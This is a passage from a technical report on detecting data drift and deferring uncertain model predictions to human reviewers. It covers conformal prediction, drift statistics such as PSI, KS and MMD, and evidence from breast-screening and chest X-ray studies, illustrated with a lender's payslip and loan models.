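| 99% | 50% | 1 | 0.2% | 13,000 |

The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage for every possible cut-off. The lender's curve drops quickly as coverage shrinks, because most errors have low confidence. If confidence were unrelated to errors, the curve would be flat at 5.2%, and sending a fifth of the payslips to staff would remove only a fifth of the errors.

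An organisation that can't put a price on an error can set a maximum error rate and choose the cut-off that lets the model decide the most cases within that limit. This requires labelled cases the model has not trained on, and a margin for chance error in the estimated error rate. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied this method to a classifier of small photographs that was wrong about 7% of the time. A cut-off qualified only if a statistical upper bound on its error rate was at most 5%. With 1,000 labelled images for choosing the cut-off, the best rule accepted 84.82% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong.

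Such guarantees are hard to obtain from small samples. Gogulapati compared 315 rules and corrected for the number of comparisons, so a rule needed at least 171 accepted images with no errors to qualify. With only 250 labelled images, two of the five scoring methods had no qualifying rule. The study used one dataset and did not test drift, and its guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population.

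### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the true answer. Suppose the lender wants the set to contain the true answer 98% of the time. It takes 999 payslips whose true class it knows and that the model was not trained on. For each one, it calculates a misfit, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. It sorts the misfits and uses the 980th smallest, say 0.82, as its cut-off.

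For a new payslip, the set contains every answer with a misfit of 0.82 or less, meaning a probability of at least 18%. If the model gives 90% to "genuine" and 10% to "forged", only "genuine" is in the set, and the system can decide alone. If the probabilities are 75% and 25%, both answers are in the set and the payslip goes to a person.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, set out. If the old and new payslips are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new misfit is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. With n held-out cases, an allowed miss rate of α and no ties:

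P(truth in set) = ⌈n(1 − α)⌉ ÷ (n + 1) = 980 ÷ 1,000 = 98%

The brackets mean rounding up. The argument works for any model, but a bad one produces more sets with two answers and so more work for staff.

The researchers call this probability "coverage", a term also used for the share of cases a system accepts, so "set coverage" is clearer. Set coverage is an average over all payslips. The set could contain the correct answer 98.9% of the time for common layouts but only 80% of the time for a rare layout that makes up 5% of payslips. Set coverage also doesn't give the error rate on accepted cases. A set with both answers always contains the correct one, so all the misses are on payslips that the system decides alone. If 90 in every 1,000 payslips go to staff, the 20 misses are among the other 910, an error rate of 2.2%. If half went to staff, the same 20 misses would give an error rate of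 4%.

Drift breaks the guarantee because the new cases no longer rank evenly among the old ones. Suppose a popular payroll program changes its layout and the model starts giving genuine payslips low probabilities. Their misfits then cluster near the top of the old list, and more than 2% of sets omit the correct answer. Gibbs and Candès credit earlier work with a partial remedy for covariate shift: giving more weight to held-out cases of the kinds that have become more common. This remedy requires accurate weights and fails under concept drift.

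### Adjusting the cut-off as data drift

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which lets the allowed miss rate move after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target, αₜ is the rate used to build the set for case t, and errₜ is 1 if that set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. The step size γ was 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 2%, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0049, which makes the next set more likely to include both answers, while each hit raises αₜ by only 0.0001. Starting from 2%, five misses in a row push αₜ below zero. For about the next 45 cases, every set contains both answers, so staff check every payslip.

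After T cases, the average miss rate is within this distance of the target, whatever the drift:

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (Tγ)

For the lender, the bound is about two percentage points after 10,000 payslips and 0.2 points after 100,000. A larger γ tightens the bound and makes the method react faster, but the sets then swing between too large and too small.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices by predicting a range for each day's volatility, aiming for the range to contain the actual value 90% of the time. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, a fixed cut-off fell well short of that target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to it. They chose the four shares in their main comparison because the fixed cut-off had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version also worked on the other eight they examined.

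The update restores correct set coverage on average over time, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls a weaker guarantee than the original. A system's sets could leave out the correct answer for every payslip from one small employer and still meet the coverage target.

The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each set contained the truth. Volatility is known the next day, but the payslip check has selective labels, as in the setting that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies. A label arrives only for a deferred case, and only after its review. The lender's deferred payslips all have both answers in the set, so every recorded result would be a hit, αₜ would gradually rise and the system would defer less and less. To avoid this, staff would also have to check a random sample of accepted payslips.

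### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

All these methods rely on confidence being low when the model is likely to be wrong, but on unfamiliar inputs it often isn't. A typical classifier has to divide 100% among the classes it was trained on, with no option for "none of these". If a payslip is in an unfamiliar format, the classifier still divides the 100% between genuine and forged, and nothing in its training forces an even split.

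In the standard early study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared seven ways of getting confidence scores from neural networks. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, and also tested text on unfamiliar topics and advertising data with scrambled categories. As the test data shifted further from the training data, accuracy fell and the confidence scores got worse with every method.

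Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data, worked well on undistorted images but much less well on strongly distorted ones. On one set of images, its expected calibration error was at least 0.18 for a quarter of the distortions. The equivalent figure was 0.29 for the unadjusted network and 0.11 for the average of ten separately trained networks. On advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse. The researchers also trained classifiers on ten classes of bacterial DNA and tested them on a mixture that included 60 classes absent from the training data. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

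Newer models can fail in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added artificial cloud, noise and blur to satellite and aerial images and tested 16 image models. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. On clear images, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on the rest. As the distortion got worse, that gain shrank to zero and the risk–coverage curve went flat. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found the same trend in experiments that included cancer images from an unfamiliar hospital system.

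*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), however, found that current image models tended to be underconfident, and that their calibration error fell as the images became more distorted. This may be partly luck, because when confidence starts below accuracy, a fall in accuracy brings the two closer together. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, since it sends too many cases to people rather than too few. But the lender can't assume its own model errs in that direction, so it should test the model on payslips with unfamiliar layouts before relying on deferral.

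A system can also defer because an input looks unfamiliar, whatever the model's confidence. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tested both approaches on environmental data from monitoring stations that were new to the model. Error rates were 33.6% to 82.8%, yet Chow's rule deferred only 8.2% to 35.6% of cases and never had the lowest cost. A test of whether inputs resembled the training data flagged every day at every station. Deferring every case had the lowest cost at eight sites, assuming perfect reviewers, but it means not using the model at all. The test showed that the stations were unfamiliar, but not which predictions were wrong. On familiar inputs, such a signal may add nothing. In Gogulapati's study, confidence alone identified errors better than distance from known examples did.

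### The deferral rate as a warning sign

The share of cases that a system defers can be measured the same day, without waiting for outcomes. If the lender receives 1,000 payslips a day and normally defers 200, chance alone will usually keep the daily count between about 175 and 225. A count of 300 is worth investigating, since the cause may be a new forgery technique, a new payroll layout or a dirty scanner.

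A steady deferral rate is much weaker evidence that the system is working well. If forgers start using real payroll software, their payslips may score 99% genuine and never reach a person. Lehmann and colleagues report that under the heaviest cloud, coverage was near-total even though only 15% of answers were right, so a dashboard would have shown hardly any deferrals. Two changes can also cancel out, for example if clearer scans reduce deferrals while a new layout increases them. If a system always sends the least confident 20% of cases to staff, the rate is constant by design and carries no information.

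### Evidence from breast screening

The best field evidence on using a score to direct human attention comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more.

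Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. Fewer readings might still have let dangerous tumours through, so the main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of these rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, the trial's limit, but doesn't establish a reduction. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

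These results are strong, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test full deferral, in which software alone handles low-risk cases. The score measured the risk of cancer rather than the software's confidence in its own answer. The marks on the images may also account for much of the gain. The trial used one supplier's software in one country, and enrolment lasted only 20 months, which gave little time for drift.

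The share of examinations that scored 10 is this system's equivalent of a deferral rate. The software was set up to give that score to about 10% of examinations, but only 7.2% received it, and the trial still went well. A software update can also change the share. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older version. In both versions, about 55% of interval cancers scored below 10, so under MASAI's procedure only one reader would have checked those women's examinations. Some of those tumours may have been impossible for any reader to see at the time.

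Other trials have tested different things, such as whether software can replace one of two radiologists, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against pooling their results with MASAI's. A much larger three-year trial under way in England will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

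### Overloaded reviewers

Chow's rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, but it can rise when reviewers have more cases than they can check. If the lender's staff can check 220 payslips a day and drift raises daily deferrals from 200 to 300, the backlog grows by 80 a day. After ten working days it reaches 800, nearly four days' work. If the delay costs the lender another 25 per case in lost customers, the cut-off that minimises cost falls from 95% to 90%. The lender would then be accepting less certain answers after drift has made its scores harder to trust.

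Reviewers may also skip checks when they are busy. In the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026), a rise in risky AI drafts lengthens the queue, and a busy reviewer's best response is to pass more medium-risk drafts without scrutiny. This result is theoretical, but it shows how review could become less thorough while the number of completed reviews still looks normal.

Some newer deferral methods are designed to account for this. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a reviewer's accuracy changes as work builds up and limits the workload. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses each reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers, so it can track a decline that fits no expected pattern. To keep such a record, the lender would need to know the correct answers for some of the reviewed payslips.

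### Over-reliance on the machine

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer may adopt it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI findings, some of them false. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Inexperienced readers in that experiment were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong.

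The effect of wrong advice can be smaller, and correct advice helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered readers' accuracy on X-rays by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. Whether AI advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it is right, and deferral sends people the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

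MASAI's radiologists used their own judgment alongside the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose examinations it had flagged as extra-high risk, despite instructions to recall all of them except obvious false positives. Hiding the marks on the images until the radiologist had finished reading may have helped, although the risk score was visible from the start.

Over-reliance on the model makes a review less valuable to the lender. If staff catch only half of the model's errors and add none of their own, a review at 95% confidence costs 25 but saves only 12.50 on average, and deferral saves money only when confidence is below 90%. The lender can estimate the share of errors staff actually catch by adding known forged payslips to the queue, labelled "probably genuine", and counting how many they detect.

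## Comparing current data with reference data

The lender has a simple check for drift, which is to compare each day's deferrals with the usual 200. It can check any input or score the same way, without waiting for outcomes, by testing whether recent cases could plausibly come from the same distribution as the reference data.

### Choosing the data

For a lender, a better reference than the model's training data is everyone who applied in the first few months after the model was approved, once outcomes have confirmed that the scores from that period were well calibrated. The training data contain only people who received loans, so comparing them with all current applicants would show a difference even on the model's first day in use. Models also tend to give more extreme scores to cases they trained on than to new ones.

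The reference can stay fixed or move forward with time. Suppose the share of applicants with high debt rises from 20% by one percentage point a month. A lender with 1,000 applicants a month that compares each month with the one before will probably miss the rise, because the difference between two months has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Against a fixed reference month, the gap after a year is 12 points, or six standard errors. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) freezes its reference to avoid adapting to gradual drift. With a fixed reference, however, a permanent but harmless change, such as a new branch, will trigger an alert every month until somebody updates the reference. If the business is seasonal, the same month last year is a fairer comparison.

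A longer window of recent cases gives a more precise comparison, but changes take longer to show up in it. If a payslip layout changed three days ago, the change affects only a tenth of a 30-day window. In experiments with images, the best detector that Rabanser and colleagues tried caught 70% of shifts when all 200 images in a sample had changed, but only 28% when a tenth of them had. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, had the same problem with a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients in Toronto. They found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one period, but a 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. They chose 14 days partly because the average patient stayed just under two weeks.

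Overall data can also hide changes in small groups. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, even a complete change in their incomes moves the overall income distribution by at most five percentage points. Testing that group separately would reveal the change more easily, but each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

The lender also has to choose which numbers to compare. Inputs show most directly what has changed, but the model may ignore many of them. Scores reflect only what the model responds to, so they don't change when applicants merely switch from a website to a phone app. For images, analysts often compare internal representations, which are the lists of numbers a neural network condenses an image into before calculating its scores. A representation can change even when the distribution of scores stays the same.

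*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to compare outputs. It proves that under label shift, for a model that can tell the classes apart, the distribution of outputs changes if and only if the base rate (the share of cases that are truly positive) changes. There is no such guarantee for other kinds of drift.

### The population stability index

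Banks most often use the population stability index, or PSI. It divides a variable into bands and compares each band's current share c with its reference share r:

PSI = Σⱼ (cⱼ − rⱼ) × ln(cⱼ ÷ rⱼ)

Every band that gains or loses share adds a positive amount. Suppose the lender sorts applicants into three bands by their scores:

| Score | Reference share | Current share | Difference | ln(current ÷ reference) | Contribution |
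|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 3% to 10% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 10% | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means that little has changed. But the lender refuses every applicant who scores above 10%, so its refusals have risen by half.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual cut-offs for the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book by Lewis, who also named the index. In his example, a PSI below 0.10 called for no action, 0.10 to 0.25 called for investigation, and anything higher might mean rebuilding the model. An upper limit of 0.2 is also common. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, for example, calls 0.1 a moderate difference and 0.2 a severe one. None of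 these numbers comes from a measured loss of accuracy, and Yurdakul objected in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018) that people use them without reference to error rates.

Fixed cut-offs also do not adjust for the number of cases. If nothing has changed and the reference shares are known exactly, PSI multiplied by the number of current cases, n, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. With three bands, PSI then exceeds 5.99/n by chance in about 5% of windows. This limit is 0.12 for 50 applicants and 0.006 for 1,000, so a PSI of 0.063 could easily be due to chance with 50 applicants but not with 1,000. If the reference is itself a sample of m cases, Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, advises multiplying PSI by nm/(n + m) instead of n. With 1,000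 cases in each sample, the limit becomes 0.012.

In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten bands and 50 cases, PSI reached 0.25 about 24% of the time even though nothing had changed. They also object that PSI almost never reached 0.25 with 500 cases and a real shift of 0.1. This objection is weaker, because a value of 0.1 would still prompt an investigation under Lewis's scheme. They propose deciding in advance how much movement is tolerable, such as five percentage points in any band, and testing whether the data have moved further. The lender's applicants would clearly fail such a test with 1,000 cases. A limit in percentage points is also meaningful to a manager, unlike a PSI of 0.1.

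PSI takes little computation, but it misses changes within a band and doesn't show whether risk has risen or fallen. If everyone in the middle band moved from a score of 4% to 9%, PSI would be zero. If the shares moved from 40/30/30 back to 50/30/20, it would again be 0.063, although the applicants would have become safer. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that PSI also becomes infinite when a band is empty in only one of the two samples. For data with small categories, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite.

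### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bands. Let F(x) be the share of cases with a value of x or less. The test finds the largest gap between the current and reference versions of F:

D = maxₓ |F_current(x) − F_reference(x)|

In the lender's example, 50% of reference applicants scored below 3%, compared with 40% of current applicants, so D is at least 0.10. At the usual 5% significance level, the test raises an alert when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) for samples of n and m cases. With 1,000 cases in each sample, this threshold is 0.061 and the lender would detect the shift, but with 200 in each, it rises to 0.136 and the lender might miss it. The test would also detect the move from 4% to 9% inside the middle band, which would produce a gap of 0.30.

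The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is less sensitive to changes among rare, extreme values. If the share of applicants scoring above 50% rose from 0.5% to 1.5%, D might be only 0.01. In their overview of tests, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test for such cases because it gives more weight to the ends of the distribution.

The KS test takes little computation, since it only requires sorting the values, but it handles one variable at a time. A lender that tests 20 inputs must set a stricter limit for each. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by 20, which raises the gap needed for a significant result from 0.061 to about 0.082. Testing inputs separately can also miss changes in how they combine. Suppose 20% of applicants have high debt and 20% have been in their job for less than a year. If the two used to be unrelated, 4% of applicants had both. If everyone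 with high debt is now also new to their job, that share has risen to 20%, even though neither input's own distribution has changed.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead of single inputs. It starts from a measure of similarity between two cases, called a kernel, which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they become more different:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² ÷ σ)

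The constant σ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. Rabanser and colleagues set it to the median distance between cases. The statistic then compares three averages:

MMD² = average similarity of two old cases + average similarity of two new cases − 2 × average similarity of an old case and a new one

If the old and new cases come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal apart from noise, so the result is near zero. For the lender's three bands, suppose similarity is 1 within a band, 0.5 between neighbouring bands and about 0.06 between the lowest and highest. The result is then 0.603 + 0.565 − 2 × 0.574, or about 0.02.

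MMD² has no natural scale, so an analyst judges it with a permutation test. A program pools the old and new cases, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates MMD² and repeats this hundreds of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as high as the real one, the analyst concludes that the data have changed.

Given enough data, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a suitable kernel can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, including a change in how debt relates to time in a job. In practice, it can miss real changes when there are many inputs and few cases, and its power depends on the kernel bandwidth σ. It also doesn't show which input has changed, which is partly why *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) favors separate measures for each feature.

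Its other drawback is the amount of computation it requires. Two samples of 1,000 cases contain about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 10,000 contain about 200 million. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses an approximation that requires computation proportional to the number of cases rather than to its square.

### A classifier that separates old from new

The lender could also train a second model to distinguish reference cases from current ones. The lender labels reference cases 0 and current cases 1, trains the model on half of each group and tests it on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the model will do no better than chance and be right about 50% of the time.

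For the shift from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, the best possible rule that uses only the bands correctly identifies a case as reference or current 55% of the time. With 1,000 test cases, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 1.6 points, so 55% would be strong evidence of a change. With 100 test cases, the standard error is 5 points, and the same result would be weak evidence. The method also uses half the data for training, so it is less likely than PSI or the KS test to detect a simple shift like this one.

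A classifier trained to distinguish current data from reference data has the advantage that it can learn combinations of inputs and then rank the current cases by how new they look. An analyst can read the top 50 and may see what they have in common. However, each check requires a new model, and its inputs have to be chosen with some care. If the data include an application number that rises over time, the classifier will separate old from new almost perfectly without revealing anything useful.

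### Estimating a new base rate

Under label shift, a change in how often a system gives a positive output also reveals how much the base rate has changed. Suppose a hospital's software flags chest X-rays for pneumonia. It flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia (its sensitivity) and 10% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). If π is the base rate:

flag rate = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7π

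π = (flag rate − 0.1) ÷ 0.7

A flag rate of 17% implies a base rate of 10%, and a flag rate of 24% implies 20%. Pneumonia has become twice as common, but flags have risen by only about 40%. Using the flag rate as the base rate would overstate the base rate in both periods and understate its growth. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that such counts are known to be biased under some kinds of shift. With the new base rate, the hospital can apply the earlier correction for label shift, which here multiplies each patient's odds of pneumonia by 2.25.

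*Catching One in Five* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Lipton and colleagues extended the idea to any number of classes by replacing the two rates with a table of how often the model gives each output for each true class. They learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar method in 1966.

Dividing by 0.7 magnifies chance errors. With 1,000 X-rays, a flag rate of 24% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The standard error of the estimated base rate is therefore about 1.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 24%. If the software caught only 30% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, the hospital would have to divide by the difference between those rates, 0.1. The interval would then extend more than 25 points in each direction, making the estimate useless.

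The more serious risk is that something other than label shift caused the change. Suppose a new X-ray machine raises the model's false-positive rate from 10% to 17.8% while the pneumonia rate stays at 10%. The flag rate is again 24%, so the formula still gives 20%. The hospital would then more than double the estimated odds of pneumonia for patients whose risk had not changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a label-shift correction can badly damage calibration when the cause is covariate shift, and proposes a method for identifying the type of shift first. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) acknowledges that the label-shift assumption often fails in real applications.

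A radiologist who reads 100 randomly chosen flagged images could almost certainly tell whether pneumonia has doubled or the machine is at fault. About 67 of every 100 flagged patients have pneumonia in the first case, and only about 33 do in the second. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which shows that the software's error rates have changed. For example, a flag rate of 6% would imply a base rate of about −6%. The method also requires every class to appear in the training data, so it does not work when a new disease appears.

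### Early tests on images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues compared these detectors on handwritten digits and small photographs. They created shifts of several strengths through changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected, by number of new images available.

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
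|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the model's scores | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on a compressed representation | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier separating old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Separate KS tests on the scores did best overall, which surprised the researchers because the Bonferroni correction was heavy. The result is also convenient, since any classifier that outputs scores can be used to detect drift. The researchers stopped the MMD tests at 1,000 images because of the computation required. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* has since reproduced the detection rates for the KS and MMD tests.

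These averages combine shifts with very different detection rates. KS tests on the scores detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of small shifts. Removing examples of one class, which changes the base rates, was among the harder changes to detect, with a detection rate of 40% at 1,000 images. These percentages depend on which artificial changes the researchers chose, so a lender can't expect the same rates on its own data. But for statistical reasons, small shifts take far more cases to detect than large ones on any data.

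### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

The pandemic allowed researchers to test drift detection on a real change. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their classifier covered 14 kinds of finding. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another that began 30 days after the first ended.

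The classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed roughly level through the first wave of COVID-19. An MMD test on combined image representations and scores detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Radiologists could plainly see the change, because an unusual pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs had become common and fewer people were coming to hospital with other illnesses.

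COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC cannot be used to conclude that the classifier coped well or was useful for patients with the disease. The labels may also have been less reliable, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports and a new disease may change how radiologists write. The drift alert meant that the hospital could no longer rely on its earlier tests without checking again, though it did not prove that patients had received worse readings.

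Kore and colleagues then created artificial shifts by adding patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined test, but it took 30% more patients aged 65 or over. They could not explain the difference, but it suggests that a hospital might notice a change in some groups much sooner than in others. When they added male patients, the test needed 4,000 images and a 40% increase to trigger an alert, and with 500 images it never came close. COVID-19 was detectable with 500 because it changed the images so much. A small clinic that takes months to collect 4,000 X-rays would probably learn of a subtler change too late.

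Averaging also made the performance figures less informative. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while results for individual findings varied more. Checking every finding separately is more sensitive, but the results are noisy and there are more of them to review.

### Representations or scores

Recent studies disagree on the best detector. Subasri and colleagues tried several combinations on hospital records with artificial errors and chose MMD on the model's scores, whereas Rabanser and colleagues had found that KS tests on the scores worked better for images. The choice probably depends on the data, so the lender should add known changes to its own past applications and see which checks detect them.

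In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) compared representations with scores by altering chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, and running them through two classifiers. MMD on the representations raised an alert in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for MMD on the outputs just before they were converted into probabilities.

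A representation test can correctly detect a change that makes no difference to any decision, so more alerts are not necessarily better. The researchers also altered the representations along directions that the network's final layer ignores, which left every output unchanged except for rounding error. The representation test raised an alert in all six of these cases, and the output test raised none.

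However, output tests were not always more informative. Changes in the average probability tracked how much the Brier score worsened, but a measure based on representations was better at tracking losses in ranking. Both classifiers also missed the minimum AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had set beforehand, scoring 0.733 and 0.714. Two other models with AUCs above 0.75 showed the same contrast between the two tests on harmless changes, so weak classifiers are unlikely to explain it.

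### Drift is not harm

The main objection to these checks is that most of the changes they detect don't matter. In *Failing Loudly*, even the standard split of the handwritten-digit collection into training and test images triggered an alert. People had drawn the sixes slightly differently in the two parts, which did the classifier no harm. Missing a change that matters is a worse error. No method in this section would have raised an alert when the region's largest employer closed, because the inputs and scores stayed the same.

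Defenders reply that a drift alert can help an organisation decide which cases to examine, a choice it has to make because labels are expensive or slow to obtain. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that the old-versus-new classifier rates as most typical of the new data, then checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. The method works for images that a person can label on sight. A lender would still have to wait for repayments to get its labels, though it could immediately check whether a data feed had broken.

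Drift can also make an audit misleading. In a simplified version of an example from Kore and colleagues, a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women every month because 90% of its patients are men. The software is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, so the audit measures 89% accuracy. If 90% of patients are later women, true accuracy falls to 81%, but the audit still measures 89%. The hospital would see that the audit needs a new sample if it counted its patients by sex.

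In Toronto, drift alerts led Subasri and colleagues to a real drop in performance. One hospital had changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model's AUC had fallen by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. An upgrade to a third blood test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) compared yearly data from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019 without using any model's results. The years fell into two groups, before and after the hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes, and the performance of mortality models divided the years in a similar way. But this is only one switch at one hospital, and the dates in the records could be wrong by a year.

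Evidence from systems in everyday use is much scarcer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, but only nine evaluated it in live production. Little is therefore known about how often alerts lead staff to real faults and how much staff time alerts waste.

*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* weights each input's drift by its importance to the model, which can reduce wasted effort. A surge in phone applications, which the lender's model ignores, would then add nothing to the total. But the weights reflect what mattered in the past. If the phone app began to attract people who were more likely to default, the weighted measure would hide a change that the lender needed to investigate.

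## Estimating errors before outcomes are known

A drift test can show the lender that its applicants have changed, but not how many of its decisions are now wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that in one set of deployed supply-chain models, every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found highly significant drift, but none of it mattered to operations. Other methods therefore try to estimate the error rate itself, using only the current inputs, the model and older cases with known outcomes.

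### Average confidence

The simplest method treats the confidence scores as a forecast of the model's own accuracy. If p is the probability of a positive outcome and the system gives the more likely answer, that answer is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If the scores are calibrated:

expected accuracy = (1/n) × Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

Suppose the lender's payslip model classifies 100 payslips with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence. It should get about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second right, so its estimated accuracy is 75%, the same as its average confidence. Even with perfect calibration, chance means the actual accuracy on 200 such payslips would usually fall anywhere between 69% and 81%. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derived confidence intervals for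 this estimate and compared it with more complex estimators on synthetic data under covariate shift. Average confidence often did best, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

The formula must be changed for the lender's loan model, because the lender refuses applicants at a 10% risk of default rather than at 50%. If an applicant's risk of default is p, refusing them is right with probability p, and approving them is right with probability 1 − p. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to estimate every kind of right and wrong answer in this way. From the lender's scores at approval, this method gives the true accuracy of 79.2% and the true total of 3.2 defaults per 80 loans. The number of defaults is more useful than the accuracy, because the lender could raise its accuracy to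 94.4% by approving everyone, but would then lose money on the high-debt loans.

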